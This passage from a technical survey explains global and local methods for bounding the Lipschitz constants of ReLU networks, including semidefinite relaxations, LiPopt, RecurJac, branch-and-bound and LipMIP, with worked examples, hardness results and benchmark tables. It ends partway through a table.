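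Checking every pattern quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. Wang and colleagues took 4.8 seconds to check the 65,536 patterns of 16 hidden neurons. Each additional neuron doubles the number of patterns, so at the same speed 64 neurons would take more than 40 million years.

### The semidefinite relaxation

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed a faster method for networks with one hidden layer, which they treated as a heuristic. Wang and colleagues derived an equivalent program, proved how far its answer can be from the formal constant, and released GeoLIP, software that computes that answer.

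The derivation starts by turning the l1 norm into a choice of signs. The l1 norm of a vector v is the largest value of y₁v₁ + … + y_dv_d when each yⱼ is either 1 or −1. Write aᵢⱼ for uᵢ times the weight from input j to neuron i. The formal constant is then the maximum of

the sum of aᵢⱼ sᵢ yⱼ over all i and j,

where each sᵢ is 0 or 1 and each yⱼ is 1 or −1.

The slopes can also be written as signs, with sᵢ = (tᵢ + 1)/2 and tᵢ equal to 1 or −1. One more sign, τ, replaces the 1 in this formula. This does not change the maximum, because reversing all the signs at once leaves every product the same, so one can always assume that τ is 1. The quantity to maximize is now

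½ × the sum of aᵢⱼ yⱼ(tᵢ + τ) over all i and j.

This is still a search over exponentially many combinations. The relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector, in a space of any dimension, and each product of two signs with the inner product of the corresponding vectors. Signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie along one line, so the new maximum is an upper bound on the old one.

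The new problem is much easier to solve. The inner products of the d + n + 1 unit vectors form a matrix with ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, and every such matrix comes from some set of unit vectors. The problem is therefore to maximize a weighted sum of the matrix's entries over all such matrices. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle in polynomial time.

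For f, the best choice of the y vectors leaves

½ × (|t₁ + t₂ + 2τ| + |t₁ − t₂|),

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. With signs, the maximum is 2. With unit vectors, one can place t₁ and t₂ at 45 degrees on either side of τ. The first length is then 2 + √2 and the second is √2, so the total is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is the maximum. The bound exceeds 2 because t₁ and t₂ can each point partly in the direction of τ, while a sign must either agree with it or oppose it.

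An inequality that Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s limits the damage. It concerns sums in which each term multiplies a sign from one group by a sign from another, as here with the y's in one group and the t's and τ in the other. Replacing the signs with unit vectors increases the maximum by at most a fixed factor, whatever the coefficients and however many there are. The smallest such factor is Grothendieck's constant, which is below 1.783. Therefore

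formal constant ≤ semidefinite bound < 1.783 × formal constant.

In the example the ratio is 1.21. The guarantee also means that the formal constant is always more than 56% of the semidefinite bound, so a better method could lower that bound by less than 44%.

### Deeper networks and LipSDP

With two hidden layers, the gradient contains products of slopes from different layers. Each term then multiplies three variables instead of two, so Grothendieck's inequality no longer applies. Wang and colleagues bound deeper networks by tracking how a change in the input passes through the layers, but this method has no guaranteed approximation factor.

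Suppose that no input changes by more than 1. If the value entering a ReLU changes by p, the value leaving it changes by some q between 0 and p, so q(p − q) is never negative. For an input that changes by Δxⱼ, 1 − Δxⱼ² is never negative either. The program looks for the smallest number L for which there are nonnegative multipliers λᵢ and μⱼ such that

L − (change in output) − the sum of λᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) − the sum of μⱼ(1 − Δxⱼ²)

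is nonnegative for all values of the qᵢ and Δxⱼ, even values that the network cannot produce. For any change that the network can produce, both sums are nonnegative, so the output changes by at most L.

The expression is quadratic, so it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest L is therefore another semidefinite program. Each additional layer adds a term for each of its neurons, where p is a weighted sum of the q's in the previous layer. The same construction covers skip connections, which carry values past a layer. For one hidden layer, this program is the dual of the earlier one and gives the same bound, so the bound for f is again 2.41.

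LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, is the l2 counterpart. It uses the same condition for each neuron but limits the length of the whole input change instead of the size of each entry. Its l2 bound must be multiplied by √d to give an l-infinity bound. For one hidden layer, the l2 bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.253, times the formal l2 constant. For f, LipSDP gives the exact l2 constant of 2, so all the looseness in the l-infinity bound of 2.83 comes from multiplying by √d.

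LipSDP has several variants. The most precise, LipSDP-Network, can fail to give an upper bound, as Pauli and colleagues showed in a 2022 paper that Wang and colleagues cite. LipSDP-Neuron is less precise but valid, and Wang and colleagues use it for all their LipSDP results.

### LiPopt's polynomial hierarchy

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, take a different route to the formal constant with a method called LiPopt. They write the quantity to maximize as a polynomial whose variables all lie between 0 and 1. For f, these are the slopes s₁ and s₂ and two variables a and b that encode the signs as 2a − 1 and 2b − 1. The polynomial is

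p = s₁(2a + 2b − 2) + s₂(2a − 2b).

A number λ is an upper bound if λ − p is never negative while the variables stay in their range. One way to prove this is to write λ − p as a sum of products that are obviously nonnegative. For λ = 2 this works:

2 − p = 2s₁(1 − a) + 2s₂(1 − a) + 2b(1 − s₁) + 2(1 − b)(1 − s₂).

Every factor on the right is at least 0, so p is at most 2, which is the exact constant.

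LiPopt searches for such proofs automatically. It combines products of the variables and of 1 minus the variables, up to a chosen degree, using nonnegative weights, and looks for the smallest λ that can be proved this way. Matching the coefficients on both sides turns the search into a linear program. A theorem by Krivine guarantees that every λ above the formal constant has a proof of this form if the degree is high enough. Raising the degree therefore gives bounds that never increase and that approach the formal constant. Latorre and colleagues assume a smooth activation function, but Wang and colleagues point out that the formal constant is also a valid bound for ReLU networks.

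The degree must be at least the number of weight layers, and the programs grow quickly with the degree. For an MNIST network with 100 neurons in one hidden layer, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million unknown weights at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. When most of the network's connections are missing, LiPopt can leave out products of variables that never interact, which makes the program far smaller.

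| Method | Bound for f | Norms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 4 | l-infinity, l2 and l1 |
| LipSDP, multiplied by √2 | 2.83 | l2 only, before conversion |
| Semidefinite relaxation (GeoLIP) | 2.41 | l-infinity and l2 |
| LiPopt, degree 2 | 2 | l-infinity and l2 |
| Checking every on-off pattern | 2 | any |

### Limits on fast methods

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make every problem in the class NP solvable in polynomial time, which almost all computer scientists believe is impossible. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that computing the l-infinity constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, approximating the constant within any fixed factor is also NP-hard, a result they credit to Jordan and Dimakis and to their own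 earlier work.

The guaranteed factor of 1.783 does not conflict with this, because it applies to the formal constant. Froese and colleagues use a construction that shows the difference between the formal constant and the true one. They build a one-hidden-layer network g whose input encodes a possible solution to a combinatorial problem, such as finding a group of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. The output of g is positive at some input if and only if the problem has a solution, so deciding whether g is ever positive is NP-hard.

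Passing the output of g through one more ReLU gives a new network. If the puzzle has no solution, this network outputs 0 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the output is positive at some inputs and 0 at others, so the constant is positive. An algorithm that always estimated the constant to within a factor of a million would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

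The formal constant is much easier to approximate because it doesn't depend on whether the last neuron ever turns on. It is computed as if that neuron could be on, so the new network has the same formal constant as g, and the semidefinite relaxation approximates it within a factor of 1.783. But the true constant may be 0. A guarantee about the formal constant therefore doesn't limit how far the bound is from the true constant, and with two hidden layers no efficient method can eliminate that difference for every network.

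Jordan and Dimakis also proved a stronger result that rules out even approximation factors that grow almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve 3SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, in less than exponential time. That hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a disproof on October 26, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes the disproof as an algorithm that counts the solutions of such formulas in subexponential time, with a proof formalized in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Jordan and Dimakis's proof therefore no longer establishes the stronger result. The NP-hardness results still stand because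 they do not use the hypothesis.

The guaranteed factor for the formal constant cannot be improved either. The evidence comes from a closely related quantity, the largest l1 norm of Mt for a given matrix M when every entry of t is 1 or −1. Raghavendra and Steurer (2009) showed that approximating this quantity to within a factor better than Grothendieck's constant is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The conjecture, by Subhash Khot, says that a certain kind of constraint problem is NP-hard even to approximate. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that it implies that doing even slightly better than semidefinite relaxation is NP-hard for a whole range of optimization problems. OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, so Raghavendra and Steurer's result no longer depends on an unproven assumption.

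Doubling a network's hidden neurons extends the result to the formal constant. For a network with one hidden layer, let M be the matrix whose columns are uᵢwᵢ. Each hidden neuron gets a copy with the same incoming weights and bias but the opposite output weight. If neuron i has slope sᵢ and its copy has slope sᵢ′, together they contribute (sᵢ − sᵢ′)uᵢwᵢ to the gradient. The difference sᵢ − sᵢ′ can be 1, 0 or −1. By the same convexity argument as before, the maximum is reached using only 1 and −1, so the formal constant of the doubled network is exactly the matrix norm of M. M can be any matrix, so an algorithm that approximated every formal constant within a factor smaller than Grothendieck's constant would do the same for this norm of every matrix, which is NP-hard.

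The doubled network also shows how far apart the two constants can be with a single hidden layer. Each neuron cancels its copy, so the network outputs 0 (plus any output bias) at every input, and its true constant is 0 however large the formal constant is.

### Results on MNIST

These limits concern the worst possible networks, and the relaxation does much better on trained ones. Wang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST to above 92% test accuracy and bounded the l-infinity constant of the score for the digit 8. The table shows their results for one hidden layer. The sampled lower bounds come from the gradients at 200,000 random inputs. The LipSDP column shows their l2 bounds for networks of the same widths, multiplied by √784 = 28.

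| Hidden neurons | Sampled lower bound | Exact formal constant | GeoLIP | LipSDP × 28 | LiPopt, degree 2 | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 135 | 135 | 142 | 183 | 180 | 412 |
| 16 | 175 | 175 | 185 | 246 | 259 | 579 |
| 64 | 254 | not computed | 288 | 352 | 510 | 1,208 |
| 128 | 266 | not computed | 346 | 426 | 780 | 2,004 |
| 256 | 307 | not computed | 425 | 521 | 1,012 | 2,697 |

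For a network with 16 hidden neurons, the GeoLIP bound is 185.18, less than 6% above the exact formal constant of 175.24. LiPopt gives a bound of 259.44, and the layer product gives 578.54. Random sampling gives a lower bound of 175.24 on the true constant, and the formal constant is an upper bound, so the true constant is also 175.24 to two decimals.

Sampling is probably less accurate for wider networks, which have far more on-off patterns than 200,000 points can cover. With 256 neurons, the true constant is between 307 and 425. The ratio of an upper bound to a sampled lower bound is still a useful check, because the upper bound can't exceed the true constant by more than that factor.

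GeoLIP was also faster than LiPopt. The version for one hidden layer took 22 seconds per class with 16 neurons and 71 seconds with 256, while LiPopt took 1,572 and 2,690 seconds. GeoLIP's general version, which also handles deeper networks, took 976 seconds with 256 neurons. LiPopt at degree 3 would have given a tighter bound, but by its own estimate it would have taken at least 200 hours even for the network with eight hidden neurons.

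Wang and colleagues also tested networks with three, seven and eight layers of weights and 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and the results changed with depth.

| Layers of weights | Sampled lower bound | GeoLIP | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 312 | 529 | 9,024 |
| 7 | 1,169 | 5,157 | 14.2 million |
| 8 | 1,131 | 8,327 | 82.4 million |

With eight layers, the layer product is almost 10,000 times the GeoLIP bound, which shows how quickly its errors multiply. But the GeoLIP bound is 7.4 times the sampled lower bound, up from 1.7 times with three layers. This gap may exist because sampling missed the steepest regions, the worst on-off patterns never occur, or the relaxation is loose. The figures do not show how much each contributes, so an assessor knows only that the constant lies between 1,131 and 8,327.

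The eight-layer program took about 330 seconds per class. Bounding the difference between every pair of ten classes would need 45 such programs, or about four hours at that speed. That is practical because a global bound has to be computed only once for each network. These figures are from 2022 and a general-purpose solver on a workstation, and the networks were very small by the standards of that year.

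Sampling also appears to be inaccurate in deeper networks. Jordan and Dimakis compared estimates from several methods with exact values for networks with three small hidden layers, over limited regions of the input space. The largest gradient norm at random points was 42% below the exact constant on a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, and 33% below on a synthetic task with ten inputs. CLEVER, which estimates the constant statistically from sampled gradients, was 37% too low on the first task and 28% too high on the second, so an assessor cannot correct for its error by adding a fixed allowance.

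LiPopt does best on sparse networks. Latorre and colleagues trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and removed 95% of its weights without reducing its test accuracy. For the digit 8, they obtained the following figures.

| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Sampled lower bound | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 |
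| Layer product | 691.5 |

The true constant is between 84.2 and 88.3, so LiPopt's bound is at most 5% too high. The semidefinite relaxation in this table is the LiPopt paper's extension of the 2018 method to two hidden layers, which adds a variable for every pair of neurons in the two layers. The ranking is the reverse of the one for dense networks. LiPopt could be run at a degree above the minimum only on the networks with few connections left.

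### When a converted l2 bound is good enough

Latorre and colleagues also tried LipSDP with the √d conversion. For sparse random networks with one hidden layer, the converted bounds were too large to fit in their plots. For the pruned MNIST network, they left the converted bound out, explaining that the input dimension was too large for it to be competitive.

This is hard to reconcile with the theorem on wide random networks, where the conversion loses only a constant factor. It also differs from the results on dense MNIST networks above, where the converted LipSDP bound is only 22% to 33% above the GeoLIP bound and, from 16 neurons upward, is tighter than the degree-2 LiPopt bound. For 16 neurons, the exact formal constants are 175.24 in l-infinity and 8.799 in l2. Their ratio is 19.9, and the largest possible ratio is 28. A gradient with independent Gaussian entries would have a ratio of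 about 22, so in this respect the small trained network is not far from a random one.

Part of the explanation may be that the competing bounds are tight. On the pruned network, the bounds from LiPopt and the semidefinite relaxation were all within 18% of the sampled lower bound. A conversion that overstates the constant by a quarter, as is typical for a Gaussian gradient, would give about 105 even if the l2 bound were exact. That bound would be usable, but looser than all the others except the layer product.

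Sparsity probably also makes the conversion worse, since the factor √d suits only an evenly spread gradient. An input with no remaining connections contributes nothing to the gradient but still counts toward d. Pruning removes the smallest weights, so many of the pixels near the edge of an MNIST image, which are almost always black, may end up disconnected. The remaining inputs can also have very different numbers of connections, which makes the gradient less even. The theorem covers neither case, since it assumes wide networks with every connection present. Latorre and colleagues give no numbers for the converted bounds, so we can't tell how much each effect matters.

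The disconnected inputs are easy to correct for. If only k inputs have nonzero weights, the gradient has at most k nonzero entries, so √k can replace √d as the multiplier. With 400 of 784 pixels still connected, the factor falls from 28 to 20.

The results of Jordan and Dimakis fit this account. On their synthetic task with ten inputs, the converted LipSDP bound was 39% above the exact constant, the smallest error of any guaranteed upper bound they tested. On images of 1s and 7s, it was 114% above. The conversion factor is 3.2 for ten inputs and 28 for the 784 inputs of the image task, so the conversion can add more error on the images. The image comparison can also overstate LipSDP's error, because LipSDP bounds the constant over all inputs, while the exact value was for a small region around an image.

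### Exact constants for networks with few inputs

The true constant is much easier to compute for networks that process a handful of sensor readings than for image classifiers. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space. With n neurons and d inputs, these boundaries divide the space into a number of regions that grows only like nᵈ, far fewer than the 2ⁿ patterns that the formal constant allows. For 100 neurons and three inputs, there are at most 166,751 regions. A computer can list them, calculate the gradient in each and find the true constant without any relaxation. Froese and colleagues also give a limit for deeper networks, in which the exponent d is multiplied by the number of hidden layers. The approach therefore works only if both the number of inputs and the depth are small.

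Their paper, which they extended in September 2026, also covers input-convex networks, in which all the weights after the first layer are nonnegative, making the output a convex function of the input. They show that the computation needed to find the exact l-infinity constant of such a network grows exponentially with the number of inputs but not with depth.

The l1 norm of the gradient is the largest slope along any of the 2ᵈ directions whose entries are all 1 or −1. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line, so it is largest far away, where the biases no longer matter. Setting all the biases to zero and running the network on the direction itself gives that slope. The function f is input-convex, and its values at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the exact constant is 2. With 20 sensors, the same calculation takes about a million runs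 of the network, however many layers it has.

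## Bounding the l-infinity constant near one input

A certificate for one input only has to cover the perturbations allowed for that input. If each entry may change by at most ε, the allowed inputs form a box. The straight line from the original input to any point in the box stays inside the box, so the network's slopes outside it don't affect how much the output can change. The certificate can therefore use the local Lipschitz constant over the box instead of the global one.

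The example from the previous section,

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

has a global l-infinity constant of 2. At (−5, 0), both neurons have an input of −5. If neither x₁ nor x₂ changes by more than 1, neither neuron's input changes by more than 2, so both neurons stay off and f stays at 0. The local constant over this box is 0.

### The size of the box

Suppose a two-class classifier scores its predicted class higher than the other class by 3 − f(x), so the prediction holds as long as f(x) is below 3. At (−5, 0) the difference is 3, so the global constant of 2 guarantees that input changes smaller than 3/2 = 1.5 don't alter the prediction.

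A local constant certifies a radius equal to the lead divided by the constant, up to the radius of the box it was computed on. Both neurons stay off in any box of radius up to 2.5, so the local constant is 0 and certifies the whole box. In any larger box, one of the neurons turns on near a corner, which raises the local constant to 2 and reduces the certified radius to 1.5 again. The largest radius that a single box can certify is therefore 2.5.

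In *RecurJac*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) tighten the bound by combining local constants from boxes of different sizes. As the input moves from the center to a point at distance R, it passes through every smaller distance t, where the slope is at most the local constant for radius t. The output therefore changes by at most the integral of the local constants from 0 to R. In the example, the constant is 0 up to 2.5 and 2 after that, so f is at most 2(R − 2.5), which stays below 3 until R reaches 4. This is the true distance to the tie, since f equals 3 at (−1, 4). In their experiments, they divided the radius into 30 steps and approximated the integral from above, so the bound stayed valid.

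### From neuron ranges to a bound

The standard procedure for bounding a local constant has four steps. A simple example is to bound the constant of f, whose neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), in the box of radius 1 around (2, 1).

1. Find the range of each neuron's input over the box. For a neuron in the first layer, this is its value at the center plus or minus ε times the l1 norm of its weights. The input of h₁ is 3 ± 2, so it lies between 1 and 5. The input of h₂ is 1 ± 2, so it lies between −1 and 3.
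2. Mark each neuron as always on, always off or undecided. Here h₁ is always on, so its slope s₁ is 1. Since h₂ is undecided, its slope s₂ can be anything from 0 to 1.
3. Work backwards from the output to bound each entry of the Jacobian. The gradient of f is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂), so its entries lie between 1 and 2 and between 0 and 1.
4. Add up the largest absolute values in each row, and take the largest row sum. The only row gives 2 + 1 = 3.

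The bound of 3 is valid, but the exact local constant is 2. The last step adds 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, but the entry for x₁ reaches 2 only when h₂ is on, and the entry for x₂ reaches 1 only when h₂ is off. Adding values that cannot occur together can make a computed local bound exceed the global constant.

The ranges are harder to find in a deeper network because later neurons receive the outputs of earlier ReLUs. Bound propagation replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines. If the neuron's input ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer bounds every later neuron's input between two linear functions of the network's input, whose extremes over a box are easy to compute. Each substitution also widens the later ranges, so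 deeper layers tend to have more undecided neurons. Other methods can use the same ranges. Latorre and colleagues, for example, adapt LiPopt to a local region by narrowing the range of each activation's slope.

The procedure also covers the kinks because it bounds the Clarke Jacobian, which replaces the gradient at a kink with the set of weighted averages of nearby gradients. For a single ReLU at zero, this set is the interval from 0 to 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for almost all networks, the chain rule gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian of the whole network if it allows every slope in that interval at a ReLU's kink.

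### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

Fast-Lip (Weng et al., 2018) bounds the Jacobian's entries layer by layer, much as in the steps above. It is very fast, but Zhang and colleagues report that it gives useful robustness bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers.

Their own method, RecurJac, uses the signs of the gradient's entries. Neither entry in the example can be negative, so the gradient's l1 norm is the sum of the entries, (1 + s₂) + (1 − s₂) = 2. RecurJac adds the entries with known signs before it computes the worst case, so it finds the exact constant.

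RecurJac applies the same idea between layers. If raising an undecided neuron's output can only raise the score, the worst case for a given gradient entry has that neuron either fully on or fully off, depending on the sign of its incoming weight. RecurJac fixes the neuron in that state. Fixed neurons are linear, so RecurJac can merge the weights on either side of them and repeat the procedure on an effectively shallower network.

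For a network with H layers, RecurJac takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with about 7,800 hidden neurons, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds per local constant on one processor core, and Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds. Versions of RecurJac that work forward from the input sometimes gave better bounds but took one to five hours.

The improvement over Fast-Lip grows with depth. On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues computed the average l-infinity radius within which the prediction cannot change to the runner-up class.

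| Network | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ordinary training | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 4 layers, ordinary training | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 3 layers, trained on attacks | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| 4 layers, trained on attacks | 0.042 | 0.074 |

The attacks used in training changed each pixel by up to 0.3, which is more than twice the largest of these radii.

### Linear relaxation of an undecided neuron

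RecurJac falls back on intervals when it cannot determine a sign. Let y be the slope of the score with respect to a neuron's output, and suppose that y can be anything from −1.5 to 1.5 over the box. If the neuron is undecided, its own slope s lies between 0 and 1, and the score's slope with respect to the neuron's input is ys. An interval records only that ys lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use two lines instead:

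(y − 1.5)/2 ≤ ys ≤ (y + 1.5)/2.

For any particular y, the gap between the lines is 1.5, half the width of the interval. The larger gain comes from keeping y in the formula, because other terms that contain y can then cancel. Suppose that one input entry feeds the undecided neuron with weight 1 and an always-on neuron with weight −0.5, and that both neurons have the same outgoing weights. The gradient entry for this input is ys − 0.5y. Separate intervals give an upper bound of 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. The upper line gives

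(y + 1.5)/2 − 0.5y = 0.75

for every y. This is the exact maximum, which the entry reaches at y = 1.5 and s = 1.

Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid lines are tighter. They also show that RecurJac is a special case of their method that uses flat lines wherever a sign is unknown.

### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound reduces the remaining uncertainty by picking an undecided neuron, computing one bound with it on and another with it off, and keeping the larger. For f around (2, 1), the gradient is (2, 0) with h₂ on and (1, 1) with h₂ off. Both cases give 2, so one split is enough to lower the entry-by-entry bound of 3.

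With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so the program repeatedly splits the cases with the largest bounds until time runs out. Whenever the program stops, the largest bound among the remaining cases is a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant. Shi and colleagues choose which neuron to split by estimating how much each neuron's relaxation adds to the bound.

When the program splits a neuron, it leaves the ranges of the others unchanged. Some cases may therefore combine on-off choices that no input in the box produces, just as the formal constant includes combinations that no input at all produces. This probably explains why a completed search can end slightly above the exact constant. On one four-layer network, the program finished well within its time limit with a bound of 12.36, but the exact value was 12.32.

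*LipBaB* combines branch-and-bound with interval bounds and computes the exact constant in any p-norm if it runs to completion. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends it from ReLU networks to other piecewise linear networks, including those with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group of neurons, and GroupSort, which sorts the values in each group. Splittgerber suggests using exact constants to benchmark faster methods and to certify small models that handle sensitive data.

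### Exact values from mixed-integer programs

Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact local constant with LipMIP, which turns the network and its gradient into a mixed-integer program. Such a program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Each undecided neuron gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z ranges from l to u, the constraints

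l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua

force a to be 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. The gradient calculation multiplies a by a slope y that lies between known limits L and U. A standard way to express the product v = ay is to require

La ≤ v ≤ Ua and y − U(1 − a) ≤ v ≤ y − L(1 − a).

These force v to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal y when a is 1. A solver can then search for the largest l1 norm of the gradient. The program includes the network's input as a variable, so every feasible on-off pattern comes from an input in the box. Allowing a to take any value from 0 to 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve and still gives an upper bound.

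Jordan and Dimakis tested these methods on networks with three hidden layers. Their MNIST network had 60 hidden neurons and classified digits as 1s or 7s, and the input regions were boxes of radius 0.1. The network for the synthetic task had 70 hidden neurons and ten inputs, and the region was the entire unit cube.

| Method | MNIST: error | MNIST: time | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
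| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | exact | 39 s |
| Linear program | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| Layer product, converted from l2 | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

The two local relaxations give much looser bounds on the unit cube, probably because a large region leaves more neurons undecided. The converted LipSDP bound, which does not depend on the region, is tighter than both there.

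Exact computation also takes longer as the box grows. Shi and colleagues ran LipMIP on a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer. It took 8 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 404 seconds for 0.05, but did not finish within 1,000 seconds for 0.1. Such times are expected because exact computation is NP-hard. A solver that stops early still returns a valid bound, but the bound can be loose.

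### Results for larger boxes and networks

Shi and colleagues compared bounds for this 64-neuron network at four box sizes. They limited LipMIP to 1,000 seconds and the two branching methods to 60 seconds. An asterisk marks a LipMIP run that reached its time limit.

| Method | Radius 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| LipSDP × 4 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
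| LipMIP | 15.5 | 15.7 | 102.6* | 244.5* |
| LipBaB | 15.5 | 17.1 | 30.6 | 56.0 |
| RecurJac | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.3 | 65.3 |
| Linear relaxation | 15.5 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 40.3 |
| Linear relaxation with branching | 15.5 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 32.7 |

All the local methods give the same bound in the smallest box. At a radius of 0.2, the linear relaxation with branching gives by far the lowest local bound, but the converted LipSDP bound, which is global, is even lower. A global bound is valid in every box, so an assessor should compute one first and keep the smaller of the global and local bounds.

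Depth has a similar effect. On a network of depth 8 with 32 neurons per layer, the layer product, which is the global bound that takes the least compute, was 181. RecurJac and LipBaB gave looser bounds of 195 and 964. The linear relaxation gave 35.6 in 22 seconds and 30.3 after a minute of branching.

Shi and colleagues also tested image classifiers. The table shows averages over 100 test images, computed without branching. All the networks except the first are convolutional. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

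| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | Time for linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.0 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
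| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

Branching for up to a minute reduced the bound from 688 to 397 for the fully connected MNIST network, but only from 5,473 to 5,459 for the convolutional one.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), which also uses the local l-infinity constant, describes these bounds as nearly as tight as those from mixed-integer programming. The evidence comes from small networks, because nobody has exact values for the convolutional ones. Whether or not they are that tight, the bounds are too large to certify more than tiny changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the winning score leads by 10, a constant of 18,638 certifies changes of up to 10/(2 × 18,638), or about 0.07/255, which is far less than one step of an 8-bit pixel. Shi and colleagues trained these networks without robustness measures, and say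 their method still struggles with networks with tens of convolutional layers.

### CLEVER

CLEVER estimates the constant by sampling, without a proof. It records the largest gradient norm in each of many batches of random points, fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima, and takes the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate. This estimate can be larger than every gradient norm in the sample, so CLEVER corrects for some of the underestimation in plain sampling.

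This extrapolation works only if the sample contains some evidence of the steepest regions, and with many inputs it may not. For example, a network might have 784 inputs, each of which may change by up to ε, and a neuron that turns on only when the changes add up to more than 392ε. Raising every input by ε gives a total of 784ε and turns the neuron on. At a random point in the box, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 16ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, the chance of exceeding 392ε is below 1 in 10⁴². No feasible sample would include a point where the neuron is on, so the estimate would be the same however steep the score becomes there.

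Zhang and colleagues write that sampling methods cannot provide a certified bound and usually underestimate the constant, and that CLEVER therefore cannot guarantee its radius. Huan Zhang, first author of the RecurJac paper, also co-wrote the CLEVER paper. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) likewise does not use its own local estimates directly for certification, because they are not strict upper bounds.

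The 37% underestimate that Jordan and Dimakis measured for CLEVER on MNIST would overstate the radius that the exact constant certifies by 59%.

### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute local upper bounds for much deeper networks, but in the l2 norm. They split a semidefinite program like LipSDP's into a series of small problems, one per layer, so the running time grows linearly with depth. At each layer, they first bound how far each neuron's input can move by multiplying the radius of the region by a Lipschitz bound for the part of the network before that neuron. The resulting range limits the slope of the neuron's activation function, which tightens the problem for that layer.

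They tested the method on a random 30-layer network with five inputs and a layer-product bound of about 31 billion. The gradient norm at the center of the region was only 0.0015. As they shrank the region, the tightest version of their bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and then approached the gradient norm. The gain was smaller on an MNIST network they had trained to have small gradients, where the average certified l2 radius was 6.14 times the radius from the layer product.

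These bounds are hard to use against widespread perturbations because the largest box inside a ball has a radius √d times smaller than the ball's, and √d is 28 on MNIST. The largest ball in their certification test has a radius of 1/2, so it contains boxes only up to a radius of 0.018. A box of radius 0.1 would need a ball of radius 2.8, in which more neurons can switch on or off.

### Bounding the class scores directly

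Checking whether a perturbation of size ε can change a prediction does not require a Lipschitz constant. Bound propagation can directly bound the predicted class's lead over each rival, and if every lead stays positive throughout the box, no perturbation in the box can change the prediction. This takes less computation because it leaves out the gradient. Jordan and Dimakis point out that the mixed-integer programs for exact robustness certification model only the forward pass, while LipMIP also models the backward pass.

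If both calculations are exact, the direct one is never worse. A local constant L guarantees that the lead is at least its original value minus Lε everywhere in the box, so the true minimum cannot be lower. It is often higher, because the network may be steep in only part of the box. For the lead 3 − f(x) around (−5, 0), the methods certify these radii.

| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
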